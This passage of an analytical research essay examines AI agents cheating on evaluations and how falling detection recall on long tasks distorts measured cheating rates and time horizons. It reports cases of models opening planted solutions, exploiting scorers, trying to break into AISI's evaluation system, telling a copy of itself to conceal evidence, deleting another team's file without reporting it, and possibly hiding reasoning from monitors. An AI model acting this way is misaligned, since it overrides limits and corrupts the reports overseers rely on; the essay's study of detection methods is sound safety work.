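The more thorough search of those three families probably widened the gap but could have narrowed it. In the remaining families, METR looked only at high scores, so it did not count failed attempts.

Roth and colleagues separated the effect of difficulty from that of the model's view of the scorer by changing only the difficulty of three games. They created five levels by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding puzzle more times. Every level had the same two ways to cheat, a hidden solution and a bug in the game. For most of the five models, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Planting the cheats also avoids the problem of a judge missing more cheating in longer transcripts.

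The Wordle version is especially useful because its harder levels allow fewer guesses, so extra turns can't explain an increase in cheating. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, and puzzles are very different from software projects. Still, the results are better evidence for an effect of difficulty than METR's comparison of two suites.

Less artificial tasks gave similar results. Rogero describes a benchmark by Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder variants. Gui found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest coding problems. In the most extreme case in AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked on less secure infrastructure.

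A short task can be harder than a long one, but length could still matter by giving an agent more opportunities to cheat. In the Cybench runs, cheating began anywhere from the first steps to the last quarter, and the median starting point without a warning was 42% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 16 tasks under the standard warning and 7 without it, and its sessions with the warning were unusually long. But Kouremetis and colleagues found that this increase in cheating was not statistically reliable after they corrected for multiple comparisons. An agent that is stuck will also tend to have both a longer session and more reason to cheat.

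Zhao and colleagues compared scores on visible and hidden tests, which doesn't require a transcript judge. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for systems under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000. But much of this gap can come from parts that don't work together, as the database example showed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that visible tests become misleading on large projects than that agents cheat more on such projects.

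*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks with a published cheating rate. Its 20 tasks, such as rebuilding a web framework or writing a C compiler, would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task five times, and a language-model judge helped score all 1,300 runs for suspicious behavior. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent at least tried something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the scorer or opening a solution file, but no exploit earned a passing score.

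That is less than half of o3's rate on RE-Bench, even though the tasks are at least five times as long. The final tests were hidden from the agents, and the designers had used another agent to look for exploits in advance, then closed them. The lower rate fits METR's suggestion that a visible scorer encourages cheating. Cheating could still increase with task length, however, if these precautions or the choice of newer models more than offset the increase here.

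It could also reflect missed cases. The runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each, counting text again whenever the model reread it. The transcripts themselves are shorter, but still far longer than the ones on which Kouremetis and colleagues saw a judge begin to fail. If the judge raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 15% at 90% recall and about 35% at 40% recall. The second figure is higher than the 30% that METR's comparison implies for RE-Bench.

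## Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones

Few agents have attempted tasks that would take a person a month, so estimates of how often agents will cheat on such tasks have to be based on shorter ones. The simplest method is to measure the cheating rate at several task lengths, fit a curve, and extend it.

If reviewers have removed the false alarms, the measured rate at each length is the true rate times recall. Suppose that each time tasks become four times as long, the true rate is multiplied by *a* and recall by *b*. After *k* such steps,

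growth in true rate = a^k

growth in measured rate = (a·b)^k

Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of one-hour tasks, and this rate doubles each time task length quadruples. Detection recall starts at 90% and falls by a quarter of its previous value at each step, so the measured rate starts at 1.8% and grows by half each time. A forecaster extrapolating from the measured rate would project 9.1% for 256-hour tasks, while the true rate would be 32%.

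Testing the agent on real 256-hour tasks wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the detector's recall would have fallen to 28% at that length and the measured rate would be 9.1%, as forecast. A projection can keep matching new data just because the detector keeps getting worse at the same pace.

The choice of curve can matter more than recall. If the agent instead had a constant 2% chance of starting to cheat in each hour of work, it would cheat in more than 99% of 256-hour tasks. Human time may also be the wrong scale. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. If cheating rises with difficulty, its rate could look flat across that range and then climb on longer tasks. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

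### Missed cheating distorts two measurements at once

When detected cheats count as failures, as they normally do at METR, a cheat that passes the tests unnoticed raises the measured success rate and lowers the measured cheating rate. Let *s* be the share of runs that succeed honestly and *c* the share that pass by cheating. With no false alarms,

measured success = s + c·(1 − r)

measured cheating = c·r

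The table applies this to the cheating rates and recall from the earlier worked example, assuming that every cheat passes the tests. The honest success rates are invented too.

| Task length | Honest success | Cheating | Recall | Measured success | Measured cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 70% | 5% | 90% | 70.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10% | 70% | 53% | 7% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 20% | 40% | 42% | 8% |

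Counting only honest successes, the model's time horizon is 4 hours. Fitting the usual curve to the measured success rates gives 6.7 hours, and extending that curve to 64-hour tasks predicts 28% success, when the honest rate would be about 16%. Cheating also seems to be leveling off. The same runs, in which cheating went undetected, make the model look both more capable and better behaved than it is.

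This makes it risky to treat the two measurements as independent evidence. If a model's measured success rate rises and its detected cheating rate falls, it may have improved on both counts, or it may be cheating in ways the detectors miss.

Missing a failed attempt to cheat affects only the cheating rate. False alarms have the opposite effect to missed cheats, because wrongly flagging an honest success counts it as both a failure and a case of cheating.

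### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs, which showed how much the result can depend on how cheating is treated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
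| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the gap would be about 16 months of progress.

Each treatment rests on a different assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures means assuming it would have failed, which is too harsh wherever it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. For example, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, so passing those tests afterward is poor evidence of skill.

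Discarding the runs assumes that Sol would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the remaining runs. That is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck, as Gui's experiments suggest. Discarding would then remove mainly runs that would have failed, and the resulting horizon would be too long.

Discarding the runs that involved cheating also left several informative long tasks with no data. METR had few tasks that long to begin with, and it normally starts with six runs on each. A task drops out only if every usable run involved cheating. If Sol had a 50% chance of cheating in each run, independently of the others, the chance of it cheating in all six would be less than 2%. With an 80% chance of cheating in each run, it would be 26%, and with a 90% chance, 53%. Sol must therefore have cheated in nearly all its runs on some of the long tasks, unless METR had fewer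 runs of them than usual. Without those tasks, there is little data to constrain the curve at the long end, and the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

Intervals can be wide for reasons other than cheating. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the noise to the small number of very long tasks, guesswork about how long many of them take humans, and models nearly solving the whole suite. But the interval for Sol under METR's standard treatment is no wider than that, and the other two estimates both lie outside Sol's interval.

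METR considered none of these estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems reasonable, although those scores can also include undetected cheating.

The 11.3-hour estimate isn't a safe lower limit either, because it still counts any successful cheats that METR missed. If METR missed more cheats on longer tasks, those cheats would raise success rates most at the long-task end of the curve, which people use for forecasts.

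This problem could get worse as tasks get longer. Faisal reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models can finish week-long tasks with checkable answers, but still fall short of people on work that requires judgment. Missed cheating could explain some of that gap, because an exploit can get past an automatic check more easily than past an expert reader. A simpler explanation is that judgment is harder for models to learn.

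Cheating rates from evaluations don't transfer directly to ordinary work. METR notes that its scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes an OpenAI test of Sol on real coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. This rate was much higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long runs, so the average rate may understate how often it misbehaves in them.

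### Two readings of a falling rate

METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could catch the model cheating and concealing misbehavior, they would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought and its extensive monitoring of internal use.

METR added that it could become more concerned if later models showed far less of this behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR had also seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR concluded that a test before release can't establish whether training has made a model more honest or only better at avoiding the monitor, because this requires deep access to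 the developer's internal systems.

Catching open misbehavior is only limited reassurance, because the same detectors may miss hidden misbehavior, and a model could cheat clumsily on some tasks and carefully on others. Transformer points out that in Apollo Research's tests, Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. This could mean that Sol recognized tests less often, or that it recognized them without mentioning it.

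A low rate could also mean that developers have trained models to cheat less. This is plausible because they know about the problem and have strong commercial reasons to fix it. In METR's view, a high rate suggests that the model is worse but detection is better, and a low rate suggests the reverse. That view is coherent, but it leaves open how a developer that had fixed the problem could show that it had.

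Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has some of the lowest recent cheating rates. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

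Missed cases alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. For GPT-6.2 Astra to have cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash was caught cheating, Gray Swan would have to have missed almost 99% of Astra's cheating. That isn't impossible, since the extreme case that Anwar and colleagues selected hid its cheating about that well. But even if Gray Swan caught only a tenth of Astra's cheating, the true rate would be 8%. Astra probably cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these scenarios, though its true rate could be several times the 0.8% that Gray Swan measured.

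However, this comparison is between companies, so it is little help in judging whether rates are falling. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% don't show a trend, because the tests were different. Gray Swan's results come closest to showing one for Google, whose Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash and cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. But these models may differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash in size and purpose as well as training.

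The averages are also hard to apply to long tasks. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks, but its summary doesn't give their lengths or separate rates for short and long ones. In the one example Faisal gives, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. If most of the scenarios are small tasks like this, a rate of 0.8% is weak evidence about a week-long project.

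Evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, fits both readings. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, ran it on real-world coding tasks. It passed the functional tests on 82.1% of them, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors flagged 16 cases of possible cheating, and reviewers cleared all of them. This could easily be because a more capable model has less need to cheat. But Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had documented a real decline in how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

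Sometimes a reward-hacking rate falls because the instructions change. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its chess ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games without disclosing this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. With that definition, it used the engine in none of five games. The original prompt may have been ambiguous, especially for a model trained to use tools. A developer who clarified the rules between two evaluations could see a similar drop without changing the model.

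### What would tell the readings apart

Both readings predict a low detected rate, so more measurements of the same kind won't show which is right. If evaluators reported recall separately for each range of run lengths, forecasters could correct the rates before fitting a trend.

One way to measure recall is to insert known cheats into honest runs of different lengths. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark that Meta built partly this way. It contains 169 runs by research agents, 41 with naturally occurring cheating and 128 with cheats that the researchers inserted. They edited the later outputs to stay consistent with each inserted cheat. The typical run has more than a million characters, and runs average 264 commands, but usually only one command is a cheat.

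Judges had to identify the exact commands that involved cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 53. An F1 of 65 could mean recall as low as 48% if the judge raises no false alarms, or much higher recall if it raises many. A judge could recognize that a run contained cheating and still pick the wrong command, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the recall figures for whole runs.

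Inserting the same cheats into short and long runs would show how recall changes with length. An evaluator would need about 60 cases at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 70%, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%.

Inserted cheats are better for measuring how length affects detection than for testing whether a judge can catch hidden cheating. If the inserted cheats come from older models, a judge may find every one and still miss cheating that a newer model hides better.

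Audits that don't rely on the transcript are more useful here. Roth and colleagues log every access to their planted solution files, so a model can't lower its count by writing reasoning that sounds more innocent. If a judge's detected rate is lower for one model than for another, but the file logs show as much cheating in both, the judge is probably missing more. If both measures are lower by a similar amount, the model more likely does cheat less, at least in that way. Running the audit on short and long tasks would show whether the same holds as length increases.

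Even this wouldn't catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. It might leave a planted solution alone and still use one it found in ordinary work. Evaluators would also need to audit its work on real projects, where nobody can plant every opportunity to cheat.

### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Evaluators can also estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two detectors on the same runs. Suppose one correctly flags 40 runs, another correctly flags 30, and 20 runs are flagged by both. Together they found 50 cases.

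The second detector caught 20 of the first one's 40 cases, or half. If the detectors work independently, it should also have caught about half of all the cases, so its 30 flags imply a total of 60:

total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

That leaves 10 cases that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 cases even if the detectors are independent.

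In METR's 2025 check of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score check found three cases and a language model found four, with two cases in common. This gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five known cases.

The estimate is usually too low, because detectors tend to catch the same easy cases. One way to measure this dependence is with an odds ratio, θ. It compares the odds that the second detector catches a case when the first has caught it with the odds when the first has missed it. In this example, 20 cases are on both lists, 20 only on the first and 10 only on the second. If *x* is the number that both missed,

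θ = (20 · x) / (20 · 10) = x / 10

so x = 10θ. Independent detectors have θ = 1, which gives the original 10 missed cases. If θ is 3, they missed 30 cases and the total is 80. If θ is 5, they missed 50 and the total is 100. The two lists of flags can't reveal θ, so it has to come from known cases or from a third detector.

False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If 10 of the first detector's 40 flags were wrong and none of those were on the second list, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to 30 × 30 / 20 = 45. Reviewers should therefore check the flags before anyone uses the formula.

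Making this estimate separately for short and long runs could reveal missed cheating that can't be seen from each detector's rate alone. Suppose the detectors again flag 40 and 30 cases in an equal number of longer runs, but only 12 cases are on both lists. Each detector's rate is unchanged, but the estimated total rises from 60 to 100, including 42 cases that both detectors missed.

The comparison works only if the detectors don't share more blind spots as runs get longer. Two judges that read the same long transcript might overlook the same edit, which would keep the overlap high and the estimate low. A judge and a file log are a better pair because they use different evidence. UK AISI found that asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor second check.
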